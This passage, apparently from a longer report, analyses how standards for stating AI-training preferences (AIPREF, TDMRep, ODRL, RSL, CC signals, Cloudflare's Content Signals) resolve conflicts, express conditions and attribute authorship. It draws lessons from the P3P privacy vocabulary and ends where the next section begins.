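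Mueller's order is better when one owner has written both statements, because the narrower one is more likely to reflect what the owner wants for that page. It works less well when the statements come from different people. If a newspaper allows training on a picture in its header and the photographer refuses it in the file's metadata, both statements cover exactly one file, so specificity does not decide between them. A company could apply Mueller's order to each party's statements and then let any party's refusal prevail, but it would have to know who made each statement.

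Illyes and Thomson note that their rule for identical paths is the reverse of the crawling rule, under which the Allow line wins a tie. Kelley's token relies on the crawling rule, so an owner who made the same contradictory edit in both systems would refuse training under Illyes and Thomson's rule but presumably permit it under Kelley's.

### The same choices in access control

Companies have long faced similar conflicts over who may open which internal files. XACML is a language for writing such access rules, and the standards body OASIS publishes it. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) offers several combining algorithms, and whoever writes a set of rules chooses among them. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson list four standard ones: permit-overrides, deny-overrides, first-applicable and only-one-applicable. The edition from ITU (2013),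 the UN's telecommunications agency, also includes deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny. Leaving errors aside, five of them work as follows:

| Algorithm | One rule permits, one denies | One permits, the other does not apply | Neither applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Permit | Not applicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Not applicable |
| First-applicable | Whichever comes first | Permit | Not applicable |
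| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |

AIPREF's combining rule matches deny-overrides, with "unknown" in place of "not applicable". If a company also treats "unknown" as permission, the result is permit-unless-deny. Only-one-applicable treats two applicable policies as an error, which would be impractical on the web, where a header and a robots.txt line often cover the same page.

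XACML can offer a choice because one organisation normally writes the rules and runs the program that evaluates them. Website owners and AI companies have no such common administrator, so they need a fixed rule. (ODRL, the rights language that TDMRep policies can use, lets the author of a policy choose how to resolve conflicts.)

XACML also handles errors differently. In a newer draft in the same series, OASIS distinguishes "NotApplicable", when no rule covers a request, from "Indeterminate", when a program could not complete the evaluation. Under deny-overrides in XACML 3.0, if one rule permits access but another that might have denied it fails, the result is "Indeterminate". In AIPREF, suppose robots.txt contains "Train-AI=n" and the header contains "train-ai=y". The faulty refusal in robots.txt becomes "unknown", and "unknown" combined with "allowed" is "allowed", so even a company that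 trains only with permission would use the page. A fourth value for unreadable statements would prevent this but make the rule longer.

### When a contract takes precedence

An agreement can lift a refusal, although no statement can. If the magazine refuses training in robots.txt but sells one AI company a licence to train on its essays, Keller and Thomson expect the licence to apply unless its terms provide otherwise. The magazine does not have to edit the file, and every other company still finds the refusal there.

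Terms of use are harder because a site writes them alone. According to the IETF minutes of the April 2026 meeting in Toronto, one participant proposed that a site's terms should legally prevail over its machine-readable preferences. Others replied that such terms differ from a negotiated contract and that their legal effect varies between countries. Another participant pointed out that the IETF has no mandate to rank legal documents. Version 08 states only that preferences do not affect applicable law. The draft does not settle which counts if the magazine's terms forbid training and its robots.txt allows it.

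A crawler cannot read a private contract, and an auditor who finds the essay in a training set may not know that one exists. *A Verifiable-Credential Binding for AI Usage Preferences* (Wallace, 2026) proposes a signed digital permission that anyone can check. The permission names one company, one file, one or more categories of use and a time period, and it lifts the refusal only for that company. The magazine can revoke it later, but uses made before then remain valid.

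Wallace's proposal, an individual draft, separates errors from refusals. Checking a permission can return "valid", "invalid" or "indeterminate". The result is indeterminate when, for instance, a program cannot obtain the list of revoked permissions. A program must not report an indeterminate permission as valid. The proposal identifies the file by a hash, a short code calculated from its exact bytes. A resized copy of a picture has a different hash, so the permission does not cover it.

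### Labels a program does not know

The vocabulary may grow, and programs written in 2026 will still be reading statements years later, so Keller and Thomson require a program to ignore any label it does not recognise. A new category needs a standards-track RFC that specifies what happens where it overlaps with an existing one. Version 08 already specifies this for Search, which overrides the other two categories.

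Suppose a future RFC adds a category called "summary", which lies within AI Use and takes precedence over it. A new program that reads "ai-use=n, summary=y" may summarise the page, but an old one recognises only the refusal and does not summarise it, so the owner loses some summaries. With "ai-use=y, summary=n", the old program recognises only the permission and summarises the page against the owner's wishes.

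Programs must also ignore parameters they do not recognise, so the same problem would affect conditions. If an extension let owners write "train-ai=y;noncommercial", an older program at a commercial company would read it as unconditional permission. The same policy would be safe with older programs if it were written as an exception to a refusal, as in "train-ai=n;except=noncommercial", because they would read it as a plain refusal.

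## Permissions with conditions

A magazine might let universities and other non-commercial users train on its essays if they credit it, and let commercial companies do so if they pay. AIPREF's format can't express these conditions, so the magazine has to choose between "train-ai=y", which lets companies train without paying, and "train-ai=n", which refuses the universities as well.

### Why AIPREF keeps to yes and no

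Keller and Thomson let an owner write parameters after a preference, which could express conditions, but the parameters have no meaning until a new RFC defines them. Until then, owners have to set detailed terms in contracts. The magazine would write "train-ai=n", sell licences to companies and grant free ones to universities that ask.

The draft contains no explanation for this choice, but the working group's history suggests that conditions may have seemed too hard to agree on. Its members have argued for almost two years over a list that now has three yes-or-no categories, and "non-commercial" would be at least as hard to define as "search". They would have to decide whether it covers a university laboratory with corporate funding or a company that gives its models away. An attribution condition would also require them to define what it means to credit one magazine for a model trained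 on a billion pages.

The group had a richer proposal at the start. Vaughan (2025), in *Vocabulary for Expressing Content Preferences for AI Training*, included terms for purposes, start and end dates, countries, and how long a company may keep the content. Half of the magazine's policy would fit on one line of robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Allow-Training: non-commercial
```

Vaughan's draft also lists "licensed" as a restriction on training, which might cover companies that pay, but it has no term for credit or price. The draft also shows how easily errors enter a long vocabulary. It calls one purpose "summary" in the definitions, "summarisation" in a table and "summarization" in an example. A program that compares text exactly would treat these as three different purposes. Such mistakes are normal in a first draft, but site owners would make them too.

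Keller and Thomson let other systems use their categories in a larger data model without requiring a new RFC. A separate licence could then set conditions on the uses named in AIPREF.

### ODRL

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) can express the magazine's whole policy, and a site that uses TDMRep can point to an ODRL file with the tdm-policy property. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) builds policies from rules. A permission lets someone perform an action on an asset, a prohibition forbids an action, and a duty obliges someone to do something, such as pay. A constraint is a comparison that must be true, such as today's date being earlier than 1 January 2027. A permission applies only if all its constraints are true and the user fulfils all its duties.

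The central part of the magazine's policy might look like this, without the price and the addresses of the magazine and its essays:

```
"permission": [
  { "action": "ex:train",
    "constraint": [{ "leftOperand": "purpose",
                     "operator": "eq",
                     "rightOperand": "ex:non-commercial" }],
    "duty": [{ "action": "attribute" }] },
  { "action": "ex:train",
    "constraint": [{ "leftOperand": "purpose",
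                     "operator": "eq",
                     "rightOperand": "ex:commercial" }],
    "duty": [{ "action": "compensate" }] }
]
```

The prefix "ex:" marks terms that do not come from ODRL's own vocabulary. ODRL 2.2, from 2018, has no standard term for training an AI model, so somebody has to define one in a profile, an additional vocabulary for a particular community. A program that does not recognise the profile must stop processing the policy, so if the magazine invents its own profile, very few companies will be able to read the file. Publishers could agree on a shared profile, but they would have to settle the same kind of definitions that have occupied the AIPREF group.

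To evaluate a constraint, a program finds the current value of the left operand and compares it with the right operand. In W3C's examples, this value can be a date, the running time of a video, a person's age or the number of times somebody has used a file. The program can get the date from a clock, but it needs a record of every earlier use to check a count. It can't look up a "purpose", so the AI company has to state what its model is for, and the publisher has to trust that statement.

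In an earlier draft of ODRL (W3C, 2016), a duty had no set time by default, but the final version treats it as a precondition. This works for payment, as in an example where a listener has to pay €5 before playing a song. It does not work for credit, because a university cannot put a credit in the documentation of a model that does not exist yet and can only agree beforehand to do so. An ODRL policy can also set a consequence for failing to fulfil a duty. In another example, someone who fails to delete a document also has to pay €10 to a charity.

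A policy's conflict setting determines what happens when a permission and a prohibition cover the same action. Suppose the magazine adds a general prohibition on "use", intending to rule out everything except training. If the profile defines training as a form of use, the prohibition contradicts both permissions. The result then depends on the setting:

- With "perm", permissions override prohibitions and the policy works as the magazine intended.
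- With "prohibit", nobody may train on the essays.
- With "invalid", the whole policy is void. This is the default if the author chooses nothing.

A void policy is less dangerous if the magazine also uses TDMRep. The magazine loses its offer to universities and companies, but its reservation in tdmrep.json still stands.

### Really Simple Licensing

RSL has ready-made terms for most of the magazine's policy. Following the RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025), the magazine could publish this file:

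```
<rsl xmlns="https://rslstandard.org/rsl">
  <content url="/essays/">
    <license>
      <permits type="usage">ai-train</permits>
      <permits type="user">non-commercial</permits>
      <payment type="attribution"/>
    </license>
    <license>
      <permits type="usage">ai-train</permits>
      <permits type="user">commercial</permits>
      <payment type="training">
        <amount currency="EUR">2.00</amount>
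      </payment>
    </license>
    <license>
      <permits type="usage">search</permits>
      <payment type="free"/>
    </license>
  </content>
</rsl>
```

The third licence is easy to forget, but without it the magazine would have withheld permission for search, because a list of permitted uses in RSL excludes every use not on it. Omitting the payment element from the second licence would be a more expensive mistake, because RSL treats a licence with no payment element as free.

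RSL has six terms for uses. "All" covers any automated processing, and "ai-all" covers any use by AI systems. The narrower terms are "ai-train" for training, "ai-input" for grounding and similar uses, "ai-index" for adding content to an AI system's internal index, and "search" for links and short excerpts. RSL's "ai-train" covers training any AI model, including a classifier, while AIPREF's training category covers only generative models. RSL also has no equivalent of AIPREF's rule that Search overrides training, so it is unclear whether a search engine with permission for "search" alone may train its ranking model on the essays.

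An owner can also limit a licence to certain countries or to certain classes of user (commercial, non-commercial, educational, governmental or personal). The class depends on who is responsible for the automated use, regardless of who benefits. This leaves a gap in the magazine's policy. A university could train a model on the essays under the free licence and publish the weights, and a company could then build a paid service on the model. The company itself has never used the essays, so it apparently does not need the second licence.

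The owner can choose among eight types of payment:

| Type | What the licensee owes |
|---|---|
| purchase | One payment |
| subscription | Regular payments for access |
| crawl | A payment each time it crawls the content |
| training | A payment each time it trains on the content |
| use | A payment each time the content contributes to an AI system's output |
| contribution | A good-faith contribution in money or in kind |
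| attribution | Visible credit and a working link to the source |
| free | Nothing |

Prices need more detail than this. If the folder contains 3,000 essays, a company could read "€2.00" as the price for the folder or for each essay, which would come to €6,000. A company may also train several versions of a model before it releases one, and it has to decide whether it must pay for each one. The magazine could avoid these questions by giving the address of a page where companies can negotiate a licence. A program could then find the terms but not accept them by itself.

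A crawler can find an RSL licence through a License line in robots.txt, an HTTP header, a web page, an RSS feed or the metadata in a file. The simplest way for the magazine is one line at the top of robots.txt:

```
License: https://magazine.example/license.xml
```

The License line applies even to crawlers with their own group, unless that group has its own License line, so the magazine does not have to repeat it for GPTBot, as it would have to with Content-Usage. But changes to the licence can take longer to reach companies, because a company may rely on a saved licence for 30 days unless the owner sets a different period.

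RSL handles missing information more cautiously than AIPREF. A licence can require a company to report how it uses the content, and a company that does not recognise the reporting format must treat the use as unlicensed. It must also treat an essay as unlicensed if it cannot obtain a valid RSL file. These rules protect the magazine's price but may not protect a refusal, because "unlicensed" only means that RSL grants no permission, and a company might still rely on a copyright exception. If an owner's only objection is in an RSL file with a syntax error, the company may never find a valid refusal.

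### Who would enforce an RSL licence

A License line on its own is as easy to ignore as any other line in robots.txt. The RSL Technical Steering Committee therefore adds optional protocols with which a site can turn away crawlers that have no licence:

1. The crawler reads the licence and finds the address of a licence server.
2. The company that runs the crawler identifies itself to that server and obtains a token, a code that stands for the licence.
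3. The crawler sends the token when it requests an essay.
4. The magazine's web server checks the token and sends the essay, or refuses with an error such as "402 Payment Required".

A site can also encrypt its files and have the licence server give the key only to licensees.

Companies that deliver web pages for other sites are well placed to check RSL tokens, because their servers already decide which requests to answer. The specification's editors include S. Wistow of Fastly, a delivery company, and they thank Will Allen of Cloudflare for his contribution. This suggests that both companies helped with the design, but it doesn't show that either checks tokens for its customers. RSL's *License Servers*, a guide for site owners, lists only one server, which belongs to the RSL Collective. The specification's other editors come mostly from publishers and web companies, and none comes from the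 leading AI developers, which would be the largest buyers of licenses.

Even a working token shows only that a company has a licence for the essay, not what the company does with it afterwards.

### CC signals

Creative Commons designed its signals to ask for something in return without necessarily setting a price. According to Creative Commons' *CC signals*, they are for people who want to allow reuse on certain terms, since anyone who simply wants to refuse can use AIPREF's format. The first proposal, from June 2025, has four signals:

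- Credit
- Credit + Direct Contribution
- Credit + Ecosystem Contribution
- Credit + Open

SiliconANGLE (2025) explains the terms. Credit means at least citing the training dataset. A chatbot that refers to a page in an answer should also cite and link to the page. A direct contribution goes to the creator, and an ecosystem contribution goes to the wider community that the developer benefits from. Either can be in money or in kind. "Open" allows only open-source AI models to use the content.

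The closest match for the magazine is Credit + Direct Contribution, but it asks universities as well as companies to contribute. The credit may also be of little use. If a university trains on a public dataset of a billion pages and cites the dataset, readers of the citation won't learn that the magazine's essays are in the dataset.

The project has since changed direction. Creative Commons' *CC Signals* (2025) describes plans to test the signals, with some legal enforceability, on Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets. Creative Commons was also working with the RSL Collective on the idea of a contribution, which is now one of RSL's payment types. In April 2026, Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reported community feedback that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". *Creative Commons Signals*, an entry in the data licence tracker datalicenses.pages.dev,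 records a May 2026 plan to build infrastructure as well as signals, and still lists the project as in progress.

The table shows how close the magazine can get to its policy in each scheme:

| Scheme | Closest statement | What the magazine loses |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Disallow the commercial training crawlers it knows | Credit, payment, and any say over crawlers it does not know |
| Shared training token | Disallow: / | Its offers to universities and companies |
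| AIPREF | train-ai=n | Its offers to universities and companies |
| Content Signals | ai-train=no | Its offers to universities and companies |
| TDMRep | A reservation with a link to a policy | Nothing, if the company can read the policy |
| Vaughan's draft | Allow-Training: non-commercial | Credit and the price |
| CC signals | Credit + Direct Contribution | The difference between universities and companies |
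| ODRL | Two permissions with constraints and duties | Nothing, if companies recognise the profile |
| RSL | One licence for universities, one for companies | A precise meaning for credit and for the price |

### P3P, an earlier rich vocabulary

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which W3C published in 2002 after five years of formal work, tested a much larger vocabulary on the open web. Websites described what they did with visitors' data, and a visitor's browser could compare the description with the visitor's preferences. Cranor (2012), who took part in the project, looks back on it in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*. Websites could choose from 17 categories of data, 12 purposes, six types of recipient and five retention policies. Cranor once counted about three dozen proposed types of recipient. In her later work on software for users, she found no benefit in showing them more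 than three types.

A website published its full policy as a file. It could also send a compact policy, a row of short codes in an HTTP header that summarised how it used cookies (small pieces of data that sites store in a browser, often to recognise a visitor). By default, Internet Explorer blocked cookies from third parties such as advertising networks if they came without a compact policy, or if the policy showed that the company collected identifiable data without offering a choice. Advertisers therefore had a strong reason to send a compact policy, whether or not it was true.

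*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) checked websites' P3P compact policies for errors. The researchers assembled a list of 55,636 web addresses, mostly from the cache of a search engine that looked for P3P policies, and added the 100 most visited websites, sites with a privacy seal, and advertising networks. In August 2010 their crawler obtained compact policies from 33,139 sites. A program then searched these policies for codes that did not exist, required codes that were missing, and codes that contradicted each other.

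It found errors at 11,176 sites, or 34%. The most common problem was missing codes, which affected 19% of all sites. Some sites had swapped two letters, and others claimed to collect no identifiable data while listing email addresses among the data they collected. The sample was not representative of the web, and six hosting domains accounted for almost 40% of the faulty policies. The error rate falls to 24% when counted by domain. But the program could detect only errors within the codes, so it missed well-formed policies that were untrue.

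There were probably many of those. One blog had recommended a compact policy that would get cookies past Internet Explorer, and Leon and colleagues found it at 4,360 sites. Their program detected no error in it. When they checked 30 of these sites by hand, they could find no readable privacy policy at half of them, and none of the policies at the other half matched the codes. Another 2,756 sites used an invalid policy, "CAO PSA OUR", which Microsoft's support pages had suggested as a workaround.

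Internet Explorer's default filter let through almost 98% of the faulty policies. It checked only for combinations of codes on its list of unsatisfactory ones and ignored codes it did not recognize. Amazon's policy consisted of the invented code "AMZN", and Facebook's had once been "HONK".

### The case against more expressive signals

P3P's history supports an argument for keeping preference vocabularies small:

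1. The more terms a vocabulary has, the more often people choose the wrong one or write it incorrectly.
2. Conditions depend on facts that the program reading them cannot check.
3. Few programs implement a whole rich vocabulary, so different programs interpret the same statement differently.
4. An owner who states a more detailed preference can therefore rely on it less.

There is good evidence that longer vocabularies cause more mistakes. An earlier study that Leon and colleagues cite found syntax errors in 73% of 14,720 full P3P policies, about twice the error rate they found in compact ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different kinds of error. Better software could prevent misspellings, but it could not stop people from misunderstanding a term. Cranor describes commercial websites that misunderstood the P3P purpose "historical" and chose it, though it was meant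 for government agencies that the law requires to keep data.

The compact policies are weaker evidence, because much of the trouble came from incentives. Sites wrote false codes to stop a browser from blocking their cookies, and they would have had the same motive with a vocabulary of five words. An owner who states a preference about AI training has little reason to lie, but the company that reads it has a reason to interpret "commercial" narrowly when judging its own purpose. Cranor considers the lack of incentives to adopt P3P a bigger obstacle than the vocabulary, and she believes that a detailed vocabulary may still have merit.

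Unverifiable facts are a more serious problem, which software cannot remove. A crawler cannot determine whether its company will sell the model next year, and perhaps nobody at the company knows. Short vocabularies also have some of this problem, because AIPREF's definition of AI Training depends on what people will use a model for.

Partial implementations caused problems for P3P. Internet Explorer's privacy report left out data that a site had listed by name instead of by category, and Cranor's students made similar mistakes when they wrote their own programs. ODRL could have the same problem, because W3C required two independent programs to implement each feature before approving it, but didn't require any single program to implement them all.

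The harm from this depends on how a program handles a condition it cannot read. Under AIPREF, it must ignore an unknown parameter, so a conditional permission becomes an unconditional one. ODRL requires it to stop if it does not recognise the profile, and RSL requires it to treat the use as unlicensed if it does not recognise the reporting format. In those two schemes, an old or incomplete program deprives a university of a permission but does not give a company a free licence. The fourth step in the argument therefore goes too far. If programs apply the refusal whenever they cannot evaluate the conditions, owners can add conditions without weakening it, and they lose only some of the uses they would have welcomed.

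### What a bare yes or no costs

Supporters of more expressive signals reply that owners who can't attach conditions to permission will refuse it. A magazine that hopes to sell licences, for example, will not write "train-ai=y", because companies would then have no reason to pay. It writes "train-ai=n" instead, and universities leave its essays out of their training data too, even though the magazine would have welcomed their use.

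P3P offers some support for this view too. A compact policy listed all of a site's data and purposes together, without showing which purpose applied to which data. As Cranor explains, a site that shared anonymous preferences but kept contact details to itself could not say so, and an honest compact policy made it look as though it shared everything. The browser might then block its cookies. The simple format therefore gave some sites another reason to send a false policy.

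Supporters of a short vocabulary can answer that a university is free to ask the magazine for permission, but asking is impractical for a dataset that draws on a million websites. RSL lets many owners refer to the same standard licence by its web address, so a university that accepts the licence once may use the content of all of them.

The reply rests on a guess about how many owners would offer conditional permissions if they could. Many may want to refuse AI training whatever the terms. A sensible compromise is a plain refusal that every program can read, with a link to a licence for companies willing to read further. A company can ignore the link and still comply with the refusal. TDMRep has worked this way since 2024.

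### Checking a condition before use

Some conditions can stop a program before it uses an essay, while others only give the magazine grounds for complaint afterwards:

| Condition | What someone has to check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Only before 2028 | The date | Before use |
| Only for payment per crawl | A receipt or token | Before use |
| Only for universities | Proof of identity from someone the magazine trusts | Before use |
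| Only for non-commercial purposes | What happens to the model later | After use |
| Only with credit | The model's documentation or its answers | After use |
| Only for payment per answer | The company's records of what its system used | After use |
| Only if the company deletes its copy after a year | The company's storage | After use, and hardly possible from outside |

The magazine could improve its policy by replacing conditions that a licence server can't check in advance with ones it can. For example, it could grant permission to "universities" instead of "non-commercial users". The narrower term would exclude a hobbyist whom the magazine might have welcomed, but the server can check a university's identity before it issues a token. It can also collect a company's payment in advance.

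Universities can't credit the magazine until they have used its content, but they can promise to beforehand. If the magazine names a licence server in its RSL file, every university has to obtain a free licence there. The magazine then knows which universities have promised credit and whose documentation to check. It could also forbid them by contract from passing their models on to companies, which RSL's classes of user do not clearly prevent.

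## Who is entitled to state the preference

A magazine can sell training licences only for work it has the right to license, and a single page often contains work by several people. For example, a freelance writer may have sold the magazine only the right to publish an essay on tides, while an agency owns the page's harbour photograph and forty readers have commented on the essay. A blind subscriber may want an AI browser to describe the photograph. They all have an interest in what AI systems may do with the page, but only the magazine's web editor can change robots.txt or the server's headers.

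When a web page carries an essay, a photograph and reader comments, the photographer can put a refusal in the picture's metadata, if the metadata survives. The writer has to ask the editor to state a preference for the essay. A header on the HTML file covers both the essay and the comments. None of the schemes gives commenters a separate place to object, and subscribers have no way to state a preference.

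Keller and Thomson do not require whoever states a preference to own any rights in the asset. They warn that a preference in robots.txt "only implies that a server is the source". The server's owner may be stating its own preference, somebody else's, or a mixture. A "train-ai=n" line on a magazine's site may be there because the editor objects to training, because an agency's contract requires it, or because a hosting company added it without asking anyone.

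### What authentication would add

When a crawler fetches a magazine's robots.txt over an encrypted connection, the site's certificate shows that the file came from the magazine's address, but it shows nothing about the writer or the photographer. Keller and Thomson allow for other ways of attaching a preference that identify its source and authenticate it, but they do not design one.

A digital signature is the obvious candidate for showing who stated a preference. A photographer who refuses to let AI systems use her work would sign that refusal with a private key, a secret number that only she has. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that the holder of the private key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. If a professional association had confirmed that the key was hers, an AI company would also know her name.

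Requiring signatures would help with conflicting statements. Under AIPREF's combining rule, a stranger's refusal counts as much as the photographer's. If both had to sign, the company could see that the stranger has no known connection with the picture. It could also let the photographer withdraw her own refusal while keeping the agency's in force, and it would know whom to contact in a dispute.

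But a signature can't show that she took the picture or that she still holds the rights, which she may have sold to the agency. The company would need a contract or a reliable record of ownership to establish that. Signatures also take effort to set up, and a blogger who writes anonymously may not want to be identified. A company that counted only signed refusals could ignore almost every refusal on the web today. It would be better to use signatures to settle conflicts than to require them of everybody.

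### Content Signals and the company in between

Cloudflare's servers stand between its customers' websites and their visitors, so the company can change a robots.txt file on its way to a crawler. Cloudflare (2025) introduced Content Signals on 24 September 2025, with three signals that a site can set to "yes" or "no":

- "search" covers building a search index and showing links and short excerpts, but not AI-generated summaries.
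- "ai-input" covers putting content into an AI model, for example for grounding.
- "ai-train" covers training or fine-tuning AI models.

If a site leaves a signal out, it neither grants nor restricts permission for that use.

Two Cloudflare employees, Tremante and Romm (2025), took the signals to the IETF the following month. Their draft, *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals*, proposed them as categories inside Automated Processing, which the AIPREF group dropped before the end of the year. The draft expired in April 2026. Version 08 of the AIPREF vocabulary has three categories that largely overlap with the signals, but "ai-train" is broader than AI Training because it includes non-generative models. Content Signals also have no rule that search overrides training. A search engine that reads "search=yes, ai-train=no" literally is not allowed to train its ranking model on the page,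 although the equivalent AIPREF statement would allow it.

By September 2025, customers had turned on Cloudflare's managed robots.txt service for over 3.8 million domains, and Cloudflare added "search=yes, ai-train=no" to all of their files. It left out "ai-input" because it did not know what these customers wanted and said "we don't want to guess".

Cloudflare has since come close to guessing site owners' preferences. According to its *robots.txt setting*, a documentation page from October 2026, the managed text now also includes "use=reference", an experimental signal about what a crawler may keep and reuse. "Reference" allows a crawler to index a page, show excerpts and link back, but only the next value up, "full", allows summaries. A company could reasonably conclude that the site refuses summaries, including many of the AI answers that Cloudflare had declined to guess about a year earlier.

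In August 2026, Cloudflare announced a successor to the managed file. Lee, in *Say it once*, describes Bot Preference Sync, which writes robots.txt from a customer's dashboard settings for search, agents and training. It is on by default for new customers, but that does not mean that all of them refuse training:

| Customer | What the customer did | What Cloudflare states |
|---|---|---|
| Managed robots.txt customers, 2025 | Turned on a service for refusing training | search=yes, ai-train=no |
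| Free customers without a robots.txt file, 2025 | Nothing | Comments that explain the signals, but no preference |
| New customers with advertising, since August 2026 | Ticked a box saying that they earn money from pages with ads | No training, unless they change the setting |
| Other new customers, since August 2026 | Nothing | No preference, until they choose one |

If a site already has a robots.txt file, Cloudflare puts its own text in front. Suppose the magazine has licensed its essays to OpenAI and allows GPTBot in its own part of the file. In shortened form, the crawler would receive this:

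```
# BEGIN Cloudflare Managed content
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
# END Cloudflare Managed Content

User-agent: GPTBot
Allow: /
```

A crawler that follows the robots.txt standard merges the two groups and applies Allow when the rules tie, so the magazine's permission still holds in the file. But when a customer disallows training, Cloudflare also blocks training crawlers at its own servers, so GPTBot might never reach the essays unless the magazine makes an exception there too. Lee advises customers with such arrangements to turn off the sync and write their own file. In *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, Manic (2026) also notes that the three settings can't express a policy for individual crawlers.

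The lines that start with # show human readers which part Cloudflare wrote. Crawlers ignore these lines, so they miss the only information about the source of the preference.

### Does a default express anyone's preference?

The 3.8 million domains are a fairly easy case on training. Their owners turned on a service meant to refuse it, and people often state their wishes through somebody they have hired. The permission for search is less certain, though most owners probably want it. For "use=reference", Cloudflare inferred the preference from an earlier choice about something else.

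Cloudflare can also argue that without its help most owners would state no preference. It found in 2025 that only 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains on its network had a robots.txt file, and few of those files disallowed the leading AI crawlers. Since most companies treat the lack of a stated preference as permission, leaving these owners alone is not neutral either. Bot Preference Sync also updates the list of crawlers in the file from time to time, which a small site's owner is unlikely to do.

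The case against defaults is that people tend to leave them unchanged, whatever they think. Suppose 600 of 1,000 site owners object to training and 400 don't. If an intermediary refuses training for everybody and 360 of the 400 never look at the setting, a crawler finds 960 refusals, of which only 600 (62.5%) come from owners who object. If owners have to turn the refusal on themselves, perhaps 180 of the 600 will do so, along with 20 others who misunderstand the setting. In that case, 90% of the refusals come from owners who object, but another 420 owners who object have not stated a preference.

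These numbers are invented, but the trade-off is real. A default makes each refusal weaker evidence of what the owner wants, while an opt-in leaves out many people who object. AI companies have an obvious motive to stress the first problem, and Cloudflare, which sells tools for controlling bots, has one to stress the second. Cloudflare's defaults can also affect which crawlers get access, beyond changing the text of the file. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that crawlers lose access to sites with this setting if their operators do not disclose enough about their purposes.

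Some defaults are better evidence of an owner's preference than others. In July 2026, Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) announced that from 15 September, new domains would block training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertisements unless the customer opted out. Search Engine Journal reported that Cloudflare would also move existing free customers to these settings if they had not changed their own. Under that plan, Cloudflare would have used the presence of an advertisement in place of a decision by the owner. The August version asks new customers about advertising first. Their answer still describes their business rather than their view on training, since a shop that carries a few ads might want chatbots to learn about its products. But the question at least draws the owner's attention to the subject.

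A refusal that differs from the default is stronger evidence that the publisher chose it. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, a list of news sites that use the signals, shows CamboJA News in Cambodia and De Ware Tijd in Suriname with Cloudflare's original combination. They may have chosen it or received it by default. Norway's Dagbladet also refuses "ai-input", which suggests that somebody there made a decision.

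Cloudflare could mark its defaults in a form that crawlers read, so that companies could distinguish them from preferences that site owners chose themselves. It has little reason to do so, because companies could then ignore every refusal marked as a default. Owners who had looked at the default and agreed with it would lose their protection along with those who had never looked.

### Whom a refusal can harm

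Both sides of this argument are about what site owners want. In the individual Internet-Draft *AI Preferences Signaling*, Badii, Bailey and Levy (2025) object that AIPREF has mostly heard from publishers and AI developers and has paid less attention to other web users. Bailey works for the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, and had raised similar concerns about screen readers in the group's meetings.

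The main concern is that site operators may signal restrictions on things they have no right to control, such as public-domain texts, plain facts, or research that copyright exceptions permit. A large AI company has lawyers who can work out which refusals it may lawfully ignore. A doctoral student or a small open-source project usually doesn't, and may give up a lawful use because the site operator has refused it. Signals aimed at the largest companies could therefore restrict small users the most.

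Archives face a more direct problem. Badii and colleagues report that bot defences prevented the 2024 End of Term Archive, a project to preserve US government websites, from crawling some of those sites. They also complain that providers of these defences sometimes treat CCBot, the crawler of the nonprofit Common Crawl, like a commercial AI crawler. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt also disallows CCBot along with GPTBot and ClaudeBot. There is a reason to block CCBot, since many AI developers train on Common Crawl's copies, but researchers who use the same copies to study the web lose the pages too.

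The draft's examples from archiving are a better argument against blocking than against a preference vocabulary, because they involve crawlers losing access, which is separate from a preference about use. Storing an old page is neither AI Training nor AI Use, so "train-ai=n" does not apply to archiving. If owners could trust companies to respect that statement, they would have less reason to block CCBot. Common Crawl would then have to pass each preference on with its copies, or the people using those copies would not see the refusal.

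The examples about readers fit the vocabulary more closely. Badii and colleagues mention tools that describe websites to visually impaired people and translation programs that run on people's own computers. They worry that software makers will prevent users from overriding a refusal even on those computers. They also imagine an organisation that blocks all AI systems from a digital dictionary it hosts. Speakers of the language could then lose tools that might have helped keep it alive.

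One proposal is that people should be able to use ordinary commercial tools for their own lawful purposes, whatever preferences a site has stated. Read broadly, this would leave the AI Use category covering very little, since asking a chatbot about tides is also using a commercial tool for a lawful purpose. A narrower version, which publishers would accept more easily, would let a tool process a page for a reader who already has it open. This would protect a blind subscriber who uses such a tool to read a magazine, without giving a chatbot company the right to collect the whole magazine in advance.

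### When is it justified to ignore a preference?

The AIPREF editors once addressed this question directly. In an editors' text of August 2025, Keller and Thomson listed priorities that could justify ignoring a preference, including free expression, safety, education, research, preservation and accessibility. The law might explicitly permit such a choice, or it might rest on the judgement of a person or an organisation. They gave four examples, and the categories have changed so much since then that some of the exceptions would no longer be needed:

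| Who might ignore a refusal | Purpose | Would version 08 still cover the use? |
|---|---|---|
| People with accessibility needs, or organisations acting for them | Making captions or accessible formats | Possibly, as AI Use, if a generative model does the work |
| A cultural heritage organisation | Making old web collections easier to find and use | Sometimes, as Search or AI Use |
| An educational institution | Helping scholars develop or use research tools | Yes, if it trains a generative model |
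| A website with user uploads | Detecting harmful content | No, if it uses a classifier |

Three of the four examples concerned refusals of Automated Processing, the old catch-all category. Narrower categories have removed much of that conflict, but it remains for the scholar who trains a generative model.

Version 08 contains no list. Keller and Thomson write only that a recipient "has a choice whether to follow those preferences" and that the draft does not consider what might justify following or not following them. Both versions also leave copyright exceptions untouched. The change therefore doesn't forbid anything the earlier version allowed.

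The change from the August text may still affect cautious people. A university librarian could have shown that text to a nervous legal department as evidence that the standard's own editors expected research to go ahead in some cases. The current text would not help much, because it gives the librarian and a commercial scraper the same freedom. But an AI company could have called almost any project "research" and pointed to the same list, and an engineering group is poorly placed to decide whose research deserves an exception. Leaving this to legislators is reasonable if they deal with it. In the meantime, people with the fewest lawyers will be the most likely to respect a doubtful refusal.

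### When a platform and an author disagree

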